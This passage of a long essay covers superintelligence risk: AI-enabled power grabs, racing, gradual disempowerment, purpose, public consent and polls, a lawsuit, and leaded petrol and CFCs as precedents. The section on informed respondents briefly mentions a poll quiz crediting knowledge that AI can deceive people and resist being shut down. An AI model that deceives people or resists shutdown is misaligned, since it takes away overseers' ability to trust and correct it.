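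A plot with fewer participants is also easier to hide. If each participant independently has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, a plot that needs ten people has a 90 per cent chance of staying secret, while one that needs 1,000 has a 0.004 per cent chance.

Alignment does not protect against an operator who wants to seize power. People could check such an operator by refusing orders, and to preserve that check, developers would have to train AI to refuse some orders too. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a later essay, Amodei proposes that autonomous weapons answer to courts and legislatures as well as to commanders, perhaps with judges holding an off switch. He would also ban their use inside the country. But a weapon that can reject unlawful orders can also reject lawful ones by mistake, so letting it refuse gives up some of the control that alignment was supposed to provide.

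Amodei considers the Chinese Communist Party the most dangerous candidate for such a seizure of power, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, including his own. In his later essay, he concludes that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI.

A small group might also gain control through wealth, without a coup. John D. Rockefeller's fortune came to about 2 per cent of American GDP, which would be roughly $600 billion today. Elon Musk already had about $700 billion when Amodei wrote in January 2026. Amodei argues that democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the whole population. If the economy stops needing ordinary citizens, they lose their leverage, and a few very rich people could effectively set government policy.

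### Whether several rival systems would be safer than one

Dividing superintelligence among several owners might not keep power balanced for long. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a "dominance doctrine", according to which even a small lead would become insurmountable once AI does the research. Whether it would depends on how AI improves. Suppose one country is four months ahead of another. If both countries' systems double in ability every four months, the leader's will always be twice as capable. But if each doubling takes half as long as the one before, starting with four months, the leader's system will double three times in the first seven months, before the follower's has doubled once.

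Amodei wants democracies to hold the lead in AI, so he would deny China advanced chips and use the time gained to build AI more carefully. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that racing for such a lead is dangerous because the United States could lose the race, the race could cause a war, or developers in a hurry could lose control of their systems.

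There is a risk of war even if alignment succeeds. Governments can count missiles, but they have no reliable way to measure a rival's AI, so both sides might expect to win. A government might also be quicker to fire in a crisis if it feared that AI would soon locate its nuclear submarines. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a country would normally attack a nuclear power over research that looks harmless, but they think an attack would be more likely if that power were visibly in the middle of an intelligence explosion.

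Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is racing towards superintelligence, and worry that American talk of a race could start one. Public behaviour is weak evidence about a programme that a government would want to keep secret. But they also argue that, whatever China intends, an American monopoly could empower a dictator within the United States. Amodei shares this concern to some extent, since he wants strict limits on what democratic governments may do with AI. However, his company would have a part in the lead he recommends, and Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying about a race with China comes from the technology industry.

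Having many rivals creates a different problem. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that competitors will soon have models similar to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, and that eventually anyone will be able to download one. A smaller group could then disrupt a country's digital infrastructure at a critical moment, such as during a coup attempt.

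Even a stable balance between countries would mainly protect governments from one another. Amodei concedes that several AI powers could each repress their own people, as the three superstates do in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. To protect citizens, a country would also have to divide control of AI internally, so that courts, legislatures and opposition parties had systems about as good as the government's. As a modest step, Amodei suggests that anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as the government uses in the case.

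### How people could lose influence without a coup

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose power even without a dictator or a disobedient machine. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well largely because these systems need people to function. People also steer them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting companies, but much of their influence comes from being needed. This influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

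People are both workers and customers. Wages make up about 60 per cent of American GDP and consumer spending about 70 per cent. A café's customers can pay for coffee mostly because someone else pays them to work. If AI does the work more cheaply, most of this money stops going to workers. Companies that keep people in charge of decisions lose business to faster competitors, and young people have less reason to spend years learning skills that a machine will soon have.

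Earlier machines did not have this effect. About 90 per cent of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago and only a few per cent do now, but people found other work as farm jobs disappeared. Amodei doubts that people will find other work this time, because AI will also be good at the new jobs. Economists often reply with the principle of comparative advantage, which says that even if AI is better at everything, it is still worthwhile to leave people the tasks where their disadvantage is smallest. Amodei answers that if AI is thousands of times as productive, dealing with a person may cost more than the person's work is worth. Even if some trade remained worthwhile, wages could be very low.

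People could lose economic influence while getting richer. Suppose people now receive all of the world's income, and their income triples while the economy grows a hundredfold. They would then receive 3 per cent of the total. They could buy far more of whatever machines make cheaply, but whoever received the other 97 per cent could outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues warn that in the worst case even necessities could become unaffordable while the economy appears to be booming.

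The state would also need people less. Governments have relied on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials, which gave them reasons to provide schools and extend the vote. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on AI profits to one that lives on oil. Rulers with oil money do not have to tax the public and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Norway is an exception that has remained a democracy since it discovered oil in 1969, but it was already a democracy then and still needs its citizens to do nearly all other work.

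The argument about culture is less familiar. Harmful ideas have often spread, but the damage was limited because an idea that destroyed the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems produce, select and pass on most ideas, an ideology could flourish even if the people it influences do badly. AI could also invent persuasive propaganda and addictive entertainment faster than people learn to resist them.

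These changes could reinforce one another. If people lose their wages, the obvious remedy is for the state to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on the state for their living just as it stopped needing their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such payments shift the burden onto a state with less reason to care about its citizens, though they do not conclude that the payments are a mistake.

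People could become powerless even if every AI system does just what its user asked. A company replaces its accountants with AI, a minister gets better advice from AI than her officials could give, and a lonely man talks to an AI companion that is never impatient. They don't intend this outcome, and none of them could prevent it by refusing to use AI.

### Whether aligned AI could help people keep control

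Davidson agrees that culture could drift in this way once people are no longer needed as workers, but he is otherwise less worried. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that aligned AI could govern more competently and less selfishly than people do, which would give people more effective control over what happens to them. If so, refusing to hand decisions to AI could be a grave mistake. He also thinks the problem would develop slowly, so people could study it as it appeared and use AI to help solve it.

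Ownership offers another defence. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, interviewing David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, points out that if people own all the AI systems, they also receive the income. An AI could invest for its owner as skilfully as any other investor. This would help people who already own something, but billions of people own very little. Owners would also be more exposed than workers are today. Someone who loses her savings now can usually still earn a wage, but in an economy without wages she would have nothing.

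Legal ownership does not guarantee real control either. British officials collect taxes in the King's name, but he does not decide how the government spends them. English kings were aware that they were losing power, though. Parliament's supporters beheaded one and drove another into exile. People tend to resist losing power, which makes a quiet and complete loss less plausible.

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a general form of this objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes matters worse but none that would correct them, so society slides towards disaster almost unopposed. He expects movements and countermovements instead, and thinks that expecting superintelligence could itself cause upheaval before it exists, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can bring down a sound bank. The criticism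 is partly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance and explain why it might fail. But Amodei's later essay reports a "remarkable public backlash" against unregulated AI, which suggests that people are less passive than the gradual account requires.

Whether resistance succeeds depends on its timing, since a general strike is a serious threat only while the economy needs workers. In a simple model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first, because people become more productive at the tasks machines cannot yet do, and then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, many people would feel better off until shortly before they lost their bargaining power. This is a problem for Davidson's plan to respond to difficulties as they emerge.

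His reply also assumes that AI works for the people who need protection. A government's AI might be aligned with the government, and a company's with its shareholders. Citizens would need about equally capable systems of their own, and institutions that still had to act on what those systems found. Otherwise, a woman could learn from an AI adviser exactly how her government was taking away her rights and still have no way to stop it.

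### What would be left to do

In his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom supposes that none of this goes wrong. Technology can do whatever is physically possible, politics works well, and nobody has to earn a living. Bostrom thinks the loss of purpose would extend beyond paid work to leisure, because much of what people do in their free time also serves some further end. Someone who exercises to stay healthy could take a pill instead. Someone who enjoys finding the right furniture could still go shopping, but she would know that her home would be better if she let an AI that knows her taste choose for her.

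Bostrom finds several things that would remain worthwhile. People could feel pleasure, which needs no further purpose, and have rich experiences of beauty or understanding. They could do things for their own sake, and set themselves artificial goals to have something to strive for. Social and cultural ties could also make it matter who does something. A machine might write a better speech for a woman's funeral, but the mourners would rather hear from her son.

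Chess is the best evidence that artificial goals can give people purpose. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, yet Amodei observes that people still devote their lives to chess and Go, and that others admire them for it. The philosopher Bernard Suits explained why in the 1970s, when he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A chess player wants to achieve checkmate herself, within the rules, so a stronger machine cannot do it for her. But we can't infer from chess how people would feel if games were all they had, because today's players live in a world where human work is still necessary and can do something useful when they aren't playing.

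Medicine is different because people value it for its results. Suppose four in a hundred patients die when a human surgeon performs an operation, and one in a hundred when a machine does. Keeping the surgeon at work would then mean three more deaths per hundred operations, and no patient should have to die to give a surgeon a sense of purpose. Even comforting the sick might not remain a human task. When Amodei's sister had medical problems during a pregnancy, she found that Claude had a better bedside manner than her doctors.

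Most people would probably give up some purpose for an end to disease and poverty. Parents of a child with leukaemia would be unlikely to refuse a cure because it would leave cancer researchers without work, and most of the researchers would be delighted. The people who eradicated smallpox set out to make their own work unnecessary. The trade also favours those who are worst off now, because the sick and the poor would gain the most, while people who love their work would lose the most purpose.

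Smallpox vaccinators could move on to polio once smallpox was gone, but superintelligence might take away every useful task at once, and nobody has lived in such a world. In the early 1930s, researchers studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had far more free time, yet they borrowed only about half as many library books as before. They were also poor and worried, so the study is weak evidence about idleness with plenty of money. People who retire on good pensions are a closer comparison. Many of them are content, although they can look back on decades of work that others needed.

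Amodei considers purpose ultimately more important than income support, but he is optimistic that people can find it without being the best at anything. He thinks society as a whole will have to work out how, and that policy can do little except buy time. People who missed being useful could keep machines out of some farms and workshops if they still had the power to decide and accepted being poorer, but keeping machines out of hospitals would mean letting patients die.

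## Consent and who may decide

A person can decide for herself whether to give up some of her sense of purpose for an end to disease, but a company that builds superintelligence makes that choice for everyone and risks everyone's life in doing so. Häggström compares such a company to a taxi driver who reaches a drawbridge that is opening, with a passenger and two of her closest relatives in the car. Jumping the gap would save five minutes, with a 1 per cent chance of a crash that kills them all. The driver asks the passenger whether to jump, and almost any passenger would refuse.

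Häggström thinks a developer such as Altman should be even more careful than the driver. The driver knows the risk, but nobody has a reliable estimate for AI. The jump endangers only four people, while AI could endanger eight billion, and the driver at least asks the others in the car. Häggström also grants that a new AI model could do far more good than saving five minutes, which counts in the developer's favour. Jumping might be sensible if a passenger were having a heart attack and the hospital were across the canal, but the driver should still ask the others first.

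### Why medical consent does not scale

Before an operation, a surgeon must explain the risks and get the patient's agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that this gives a single non-expert patient a veto, even against the will of many doctors. For example, a Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion on religious grounds. Doctors must respect a refusal even when it harms public health, as when nobody will volunteer to test a useful drug. So if superintelligence is like surgery, as Bostrom suggests, it requires the patient's agreement as well as a good expected result.

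Nobody can launch superintelligence only for those who want it, whereas a surgeon can accept one patient's refusal and still operate on the next. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has described the same problem for engineering projects. Giving everyone affected a veto would let a single objector stop any railway or power station, and would end the technological progress that has made people richer. Without a veto, some people bear a risk they never accepted. Hansson thinks it wrong to call the arrangement without a veto informed consent because, as Häggström quotes him, it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

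Hansson also objects that planners often cannot say exactly who is affected, and that consent only lets people accept or reject a finished proposal, when they should help shape the alternatives. For instance, a vote between launching superintelligence and banning it permanently would leave out a short pause and Aguirre's narrower tools.

### Driving and air pollution

People already impose risks of death on one another without asking. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, including pedestrians who never agreed to share the streets with cars. Hansson's *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) proposes that everyone has a moral right not to be exposed to risk, but that this right can be overridden if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed.

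Driving roughly passes the test of not leaving the people it endangers worse off, because pedestrians also rely on ambulances and deliveries. Air pollution often fails this test, as when a power station's neighbours breathe its smoke while a distant city uses the electricity. The neighbours are then worse off unless the owner cleans up the smoke or compensates them.

Launching superintelligence might pass the test if Bostrom's life expectancy estimates are right and everyone gets the treatment. But the test applies to each person rather than to the average, so a launch would fail if only a few people got the treatment.

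Driving is also a poor precedent because governments know how many people cars kill and have introduced seat belts and speed limits in response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between failure rates learned from long experience and experts' estimates for a new type of component. Every estimate of extinction risk from AI is of the second kind. At most, driving shows that people may impose small risks that they can measure and reduce.

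### What would make a vote valid

Häggström proposes collective consent through democratic elections, provided that AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters understand it. He wrote in 2025 that neither condition was met. He has since said that developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Americans make up about 4 per cent of humanity, so even a unanimous American vote would fall far short.

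The vote would also have to come while people could still refuse, and governments would need some way to enforce a "no". An ordinary election is weak evidence of consent, because people can vote for a candidate because they like the candidate's tax policy without agreeing to the candidate's AI policy.

Even a fair vote would not give the majority unlimited power over the minority. Most people would think it wrong to take a healthy man's kidney by majority vote, even to save a life. But elected governments have conscripted soldiers and sent them to their deaths. People mostly accept this when the country is in serious danger, and even then governments usually exempt children. A vote to launch superintelligence would therefore be easier to defend if humanity faced another grave threat. A vote would make the launch more legitimate than a company's private decision, but those who voted against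 it would still not have consented.

### People who would want the risk

A halt also denies possible benefits to people who have not agreed to it. Some of the 170,000 people who die each day might have accepted the dangers of AI for a chance of a cure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that its proposed halt would give up beneficial uses of AI, but argues that accepting even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is inconsistent with how governments manage other risks.

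A dying woman may take an experimental drug if she risks only her own life. But if the factory making the drug had a one in ten chance of exploding and killing the whole town, the townspeople could reasonably refuse to let it operate, even if she died as a result. They would not be killing her, whereas the factory might kill them. They would still have a strong reason to pay for a safer way of making the drug. Bostrom would add that everyone in the town is dying too, only more slowly. This gives the townspeople a reason to want the factory, but it does not entitle the owner to start it without asking them.

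People would also answer differently. As Bostrom argues, the old, the ill and the poor have less to lose and more to gain from a launch. A research project at Stockholm University defends the view that the strength of a person's right against a risk depends on their attitude to risk. If so, a launch would wrong a cautious 25-year-old more than a patient who would welcome it. But the two cannot have separate launches, and the result of a vote would depend on who could take part.

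Suppose a launch has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone and otherwise adds 40 years to each life. It raises life expectancy for people with less than 40 years left and lowers it for people with more. In a village of ten, four adults have 30 years left, three adults have 50 and three children have 70. If the adults vote in their own interest, they launch by four votes to three. Yet six of the ten villagers lose, and the village loses 40 expected years of life in total. Giving parents extra votes for their children would help only if the parents voted in the children's interest.

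In a worldwide vote, billions of poor people might reasonably accept more risk than voters in rich countries would. Excluding them would silence many of the people with the most to gain. But if a mother accepts a high risk because her family has no clean water, that is also a reason for governments to supply the water, which they can do without superintelligence.

### What people say when asked

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports doing so (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Barack Obama's national security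 adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. Fortune (2025) also named Steve Bannon, an ally of Donald Trump, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, said it was simply a request for adequate safety measures and not a ban in the usual sense. His description covers only the first condition. Under the second, developers would need public support even for a superintelligence that scientists considered safe. The statement does not specify how much support they would need or from which countries.

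Polls are a better guide to public opinion than petitions, because people who sign a petition are not a representative sample. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) summarises a poll released alongside the statement. Anthropic (2026) published a much larger survey, which the polling company YouGov carried out. Pew Research Center (2026) asked about AI in everyday life.

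| Poll | Sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | How should superhuman AI be developed? | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never; 5% said as quickly as possible |
| The same poll | The same | Support for an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% in favour |
| Anthropic, November–December 2025 | 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over | Which three measures would best ensure that AI benefits humanity? | 27% included slowing development for safety; 47% included legal liability for harm |
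| The same survey | The same | Whom do you trust to make decisions about AI? | 15% trusted AI companies, 20% the federal government and 43% independent experts |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 3,488 US adults | How does the increased use of AI in daily life make you feel? | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited, 37% equally both |

The wording and format of a question strongly affect how people answer. Almost two-thirds of people supported a pause when asked about it directly, but only 27 per cent put slowing down among their three preferred measures. These results are compatible, because people asked only about a pause can support it without giving up another measure, while choosing it from a list means leaving something else out. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* gives an older example, comparing two American polls. In one, from 2023, 49 per cent said AI development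 was too fast, while 72 per cent in the other preferred to slow it down.

The Future of Life Institute campaigns against superintelligence. According to the full report on its poll, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents were told before giving their opinions that superhuman AI might follow expert-level AI within weeks, that supporters expect enormous benefits and that critics warn of extreme risks. Respondents tended to agree with whatever policy they saw. Regulating AI "like software" was even more popular than an immediate pause, so more than a quarter of respondents must have supported both.

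Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But the 95 per cent includes people who were unsure, and about 11 per cent who would let companies develop superhuman AI through normal business processes.

The poll also gives some evidence against Bostrom's account of who should want an early launch. Opponents of superhuman AI tended to be older, with 45 per cent aged 55 or over, while 39 per cent of supporters were under 35. An immediate pause was the second most popular policy in households with incomes below $50,000, but it did not make the top three in richer households. But poor Americans are still rich by world standards. Bostrom himself notes that an old man may favour delay for his grandchild's sake, and that people may disagree about the risks or misjudge their own interests. Häggström replies that launching because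 people are confused about what they want would be paternalistic.

All these polls surveyed Americans, and none covered what risk of death people would accept for a much longer life. Still, the results consistently show that few Americans want AI companies to make the decisions or to develop superhuman AI as fast as possible. The second condition in the statement is therefore far from met in the country where most of the leading developers are based. Support for a complete halt is less certain.

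### Whether the public is well informed

Even strong public support would be poor consent if people misunderstood what was coming. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared American adults with Anthropic staff. It found that 91 per cent of the staff but 39 per cent of the public expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, but 5 per cent of American workers, expect AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their present work by then. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the samples as 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees, and adds that the two groups largely agree about what AI can do now.

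If the staff are right, most voters would be consenting to something they expect much later or not at all. If the public is right, Anthropic's employees are basing decisions that affect everyone on mistaken forecasts. The staff know more about unreleased models, but people who expect AI to transform the world are also more likely to work at Anthropic. Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* calls a wide gap between experts and the public a sign that society's division of intellectual labour has failed. He adds that for a non-expert, the chance that the experts are wrong may be a large part of the risk.

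It is unclear whether better information would make people more or less opposed to developing superhuman AI. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 72 per cent of those who scored highest on a quiz about AI's abilities opposed developing it under current conditions, compared with 49 per cent of those who scored lowest. But respondents earned points for knowing that AI can deceive people and resist being shut down, so the quiz partly measured knowledge of the dangers. People who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were unusually open to unrestricted development.

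### An attempt to settle the matter in court

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco under California's Unfair Competition Law. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, Swenson reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the development of superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI, among the practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful. No court had ruled on the claims when Bot Mutiny's article was published on 13 November.

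Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings, such as Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 per cent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly".

A court can protect people who would lose a vote, since a plaintiff does not need majority support. But the judge would rule only on whether five companies broke California law, which would not settle whether humanity accepts the risk, and an order would not bind the companies' foreign rivals. A freeze would also take the choice away from patients who wanted to accept the risk.

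The complaint also quotes a share prospectus in which Anthropic warns that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. That is a problem for legal liability, the most popular measure in Anthropic's survey. The threat of damages can make a company careful about harms it could pay for, but no company could pay for the deaths of a tenth of humanity, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

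## Products sold before their harms were governed: leaded petrol and CFCs

Companies have in the past exposed nearly everyone on Earth to a risk without asking them. From 1923 they sold petrol with added lead, a poison that damages children's brains. From the early 1930s they sold chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, led the development of both products. American officials limited lead in petrol on health grounds 51 years after the first warning, whereas governments agreed to cut CFCs only 13 years after scientists first suspected that the gases damaged the ozone layer.

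In 1980 the British philosopher David Collingridge described what he called the control dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but cannot yet foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

The usual answer to the first half of this dilemma is the precautionary principle. Under the version governments adopted at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment. This version leaves open how strong the evidence of a threat must be and who must supply it. A stricter version keeps a product off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe, which also holds back harmless products whose safety is hard to prove.

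### The first warnings about lead

General Motors wanted engines that compressed the fuel more before burning it, because they would get more work out of each gallon. But at high compression, ordinary petrol burned too suddenly and made the engine knock. In December 1921, Midgley's laboratory found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead per gallon stopped the knocking. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) reports that there were other remedies, at least one of them technically better, but that a penny's worth of tetraethyl lead treated a gallon and Midgley expected profits of about $36 million a year.

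Doctors had long known that lead was poisonous. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health" from leaded petrol, because lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. An assistant surgeon general wanted experiments. According to Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?*, the head of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether the fuel was dangerous. He recommended relying on the industry for data.

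The Surgeon General then asked the industrialist Pierre du Pont whether anyone had considered the effects on public health. Midgley replied that the question had received "very serious consideration", although there was "no actual experimental data". He was still confident that the average street would contain too little lead to detect. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923.

General Motors later paid the US Bureau of Mines, a government agency, to study the danger. The first contract left the bureau fairly free to report its conclusions, but in June 1924 the company demanded to comment on all manuscripts before publication. Soon afterwards the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and its partners had set up to sell the additive, obtained the right to approve them. Bureau officials even wrote "ethyl" instead of "lead" in letters to one another. Before the bureau had published anything,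 a General Motors research director told the American Medical Association that the results would show no danger from exhaust fumes.

In late October 1924, at least five men died within days of each other at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that made the lead additive for petrol. They had suffered hallucinations and violent fits. Another 35 of the plant's 49 workers were severely poisoned, and at least six men had already died at two other plants. A supervisor suggested that the victims had gone insane because they "worked too hard". The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines reported that the danger to the public seemed remote. Needleman and Gee report in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that leading medical scientists thought the bureau had tested too few animals for too short a time. New York City, Philadelphia and several other places banned leaded petrol.

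### One day in May 1925

On 20 May 1925 the Surgeon General brought company representatives, doctors and trade unionists together in Washington. In his opening remarks, recorded in the United States Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), he said that no federal law allowed him to restrict leaded petrol even if it proved harmful, and that his service had not had the money to study it. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who had worked on poison gas during the war, pointed out that the government would have had full authority over petrol if it had been a food.

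Much of the argument was about whether the makers had to prove leaded petrol safe or its critics had to prove it harmful. Joseph Aub of Harvard calculated that if all American petrol contained lead, cars would spread 50,000 tons of it across the country every year. He wanted proof that this was not poisonous before sales resumed. Frank Howard of Ethyl called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that might make a gallon of petrol go 50 per cent further, and said that only proof of harm could justify giving it up. Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, promised that if anyone showed an actual danger to the public, sales would stop "from that moment".

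Such proof would be hard to get. Lead builds up slowly in the body, and Henderson thought that not one good doctor in a thousand would recognise a mild case of poisoning from inhaling it. The fuel's defenders pointed to 27 months of sales without any known poisoning among the public. One of Kehoe's experiments showed how easily researchers could miss an effect. He had put leaded petrol on the skin of some guinea pigs and compared them with untreated ones, but both groups contained about the same amount of lead because dust from stored cans of the additive had contaminated the room. Kehoe admitted that this had spoiled the experiment, and Henderson called it a fair illustration of what to expect wherever people handled the substance.

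Henderson also accurately predicted that conditions would worsen so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed the danger. Rosner and Markowitz place this prediction at the conference, but Mielke (2018), in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, dates it to a speech on 21 April.

Alice Hamilton of Harvard, one of the country's leading authorities on lead poisoning, urged chemists to find a substitute. She recalled that during the war Britain had replaced a poisonous coating for fighter planes after 12 deaths, although it badly needed the planes. Midgley had said a month earlier that science knew of no other material that would do the job. Yet in 1921 he had driven to an engineers' meeting in a car that ran on petrol with 30 per cent alcohol, and had praised alcohol's "tremendous advantages". The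 drawback was the price, which he estimated at two dollars a gallon for alcohol made from farm waste. Even so, about two dozen industrial countries were already using other anti-knock additives, mostly alcohol.

Ethyl had suspended sales before the conference. The delegates endorsed the suspension and asked the Surgeon General to appoint an expert committee to investigate, entirely at public expense. In seven months, the experts studied 252 drivers, garage hands and factory workers, and found "no good grounds" for a ban. They also warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease, and urged Congress to fund further research. The Public Health Service never did that research, and sales resumed in 1926.

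### Forty years of company research

For the next four decades, Ethyl and General Motors paid for nearly all research on leaded petrol, and Kehoe directed much of it. He held that lead was natural in the human body and harmless below a threshold, which he put at 60 micrograms per decilitre of blood for children. Later studies found damage at 5 micrograms per decilitre.

His human studies had the same problem as his guinea pig studies. He compared men who handled the additive with others at the same plant, found lead in both groups, and concluded that it could not be very harmful. After critics objected, he looked for people with no exposure in a remote Mexican village. He found lead in their food, utensils and excreta too, and took this as further evidence that lead was natural.

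The geochemist Clair Patterson exposed the error in 1965. He had learned to measure traces of lead while working out the age of the Earth, and found that modern people carried about 600 times as much as their preindustrial ancestors, so the villagers' lead was common but not natural. Kehoe, asked to review Patterson's paper, recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. Patterson then lost research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. In 1979, Needleman, a paediatrician, used newly available public funds to study the milk teeth of more than 2,000 children. Those with more lead in their teeth had lower IQs, even when they showed no obvious signs of poisoning.

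By then the United States was already removing lead from petrol, partly because lead ruins the platinum in catalytic converters. General Motors had announced in 1970 that it would fit these to its cars to reduce other pollution. The new Environmental Protection Agency feared that lead would return if engineers found a substitute for platinum, so in December 1973 it also set limits on health grounds. Bridbord and Hanson, who had drafted these limits, stress in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (2009) how important independent scientists were to the decision. Ethyl and DuPont sued, but in 1976 an appeals court held that regulation should "precede, and hopefully prevent, the perceived harm", an early statement of the precautionary principle that the Rio Declaration included in 1992.

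The United States completed its phase-out in 1995. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, nearly 99 years after Clark's warning.

### What the lead did

In the early 1970s, American cars gave off about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year, more than four times the amount Aub had calculated. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimate that childhood exposure to lead lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, an average of 2.6 per person.

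The researchers started with blood tests of 11,616 children aged one to five from national surveys between 1976 and 2016. For 1940 to 1975, when there were no such surveys, they estimated children's blood lead from US leaded petrol use, using the relationship between the two in later years. They then divided the people born each year into seven bands of blood lead, multiplied the number in each band by the IQ loss that earlier research had found at that level, and added up the results. The worst-affected group, the 20.8 million people born between 1966 and 1970, lost an average of 5.9 IQ points each, or about 123 million points in total.

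The total includes lead from paint and pipes, so petrol did not cause all of the loss, although it was the main source of exposure from the 1940s to the late 1980s. The total leaves out people who had died by 2015 and people in other countries. Losing a few IQ points may make little difference to one person, but it matters a good deal across a population. If average IQ falls by five points, the share of people with an IQ below 70 roughly doubles, from 2.3 to 4.8 per cent.

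### Whether more knowledge would have helped

The control dilemma explains part of this history. Nobody in 1925 could have shown that a little lead lowers a child's intelligence, and according to Mielke, no instrument before the 1940s could measure lead in quantities small enough to reveal its effects on health. By the 1970s, almost every car ran on leaded petrol, and phasing it out took two decades.

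By May 1925, experts had identified the danger of leaded petrol and pointed to alternatives, and the product was already off the market, so control would never be easier. The government was held back less by ignorance than by a lack of legal power to act, money for research, and a rule for what to do while the evidence was incomplete. Later change was sometimes quick. Once General Motors needed unleaded petrol for its catalytic converters, the oil industry had it on sale across the country within about five years.

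The Rio version of the precautionary principle would have supported keeping sales suspended for a longer study. That would have meant a few more years of less efficient engines or more expensive fuel. Francis Patterson, who headed industrial hygiene for the state of Pennsylvania, objected at the conference that people already used lead in paint and batteries, and nobody proposed to ban those. Hamilton had already given the best answer to this when she said that a factory can protect its workers, but "how are you going to control the whole country?"

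Requiring proof of safety might not have been enough either. The Bureau of Mines had already declared the fuel safe in a study paid for by the fuel's maker. The rule would have worked only if independent researchers had run the tests for long enough.

### CFCs and the ozone layer

Nobody foresaw the harm from CFCs when they were new. In the 1920s, refrigerators used gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, and leaks sometimes killed people. Midgley and his colleagues developed a CFC as a safer alternative in 1928. Two years later, at a meeting of chemists, Midgley inhaled some and blew out a candle with it to show that it was neither poisonous nor flammable. Even a strict rule requiring makers to prove their products safe would have allowed CFCs, because they would have passed every test anyone then knew to run.

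CFCs were safe in a kitchen because they hardly react with anything, and for the same reason they last long enough to reach the stratosphere. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what would happen there. Strong ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms, which then destroy ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

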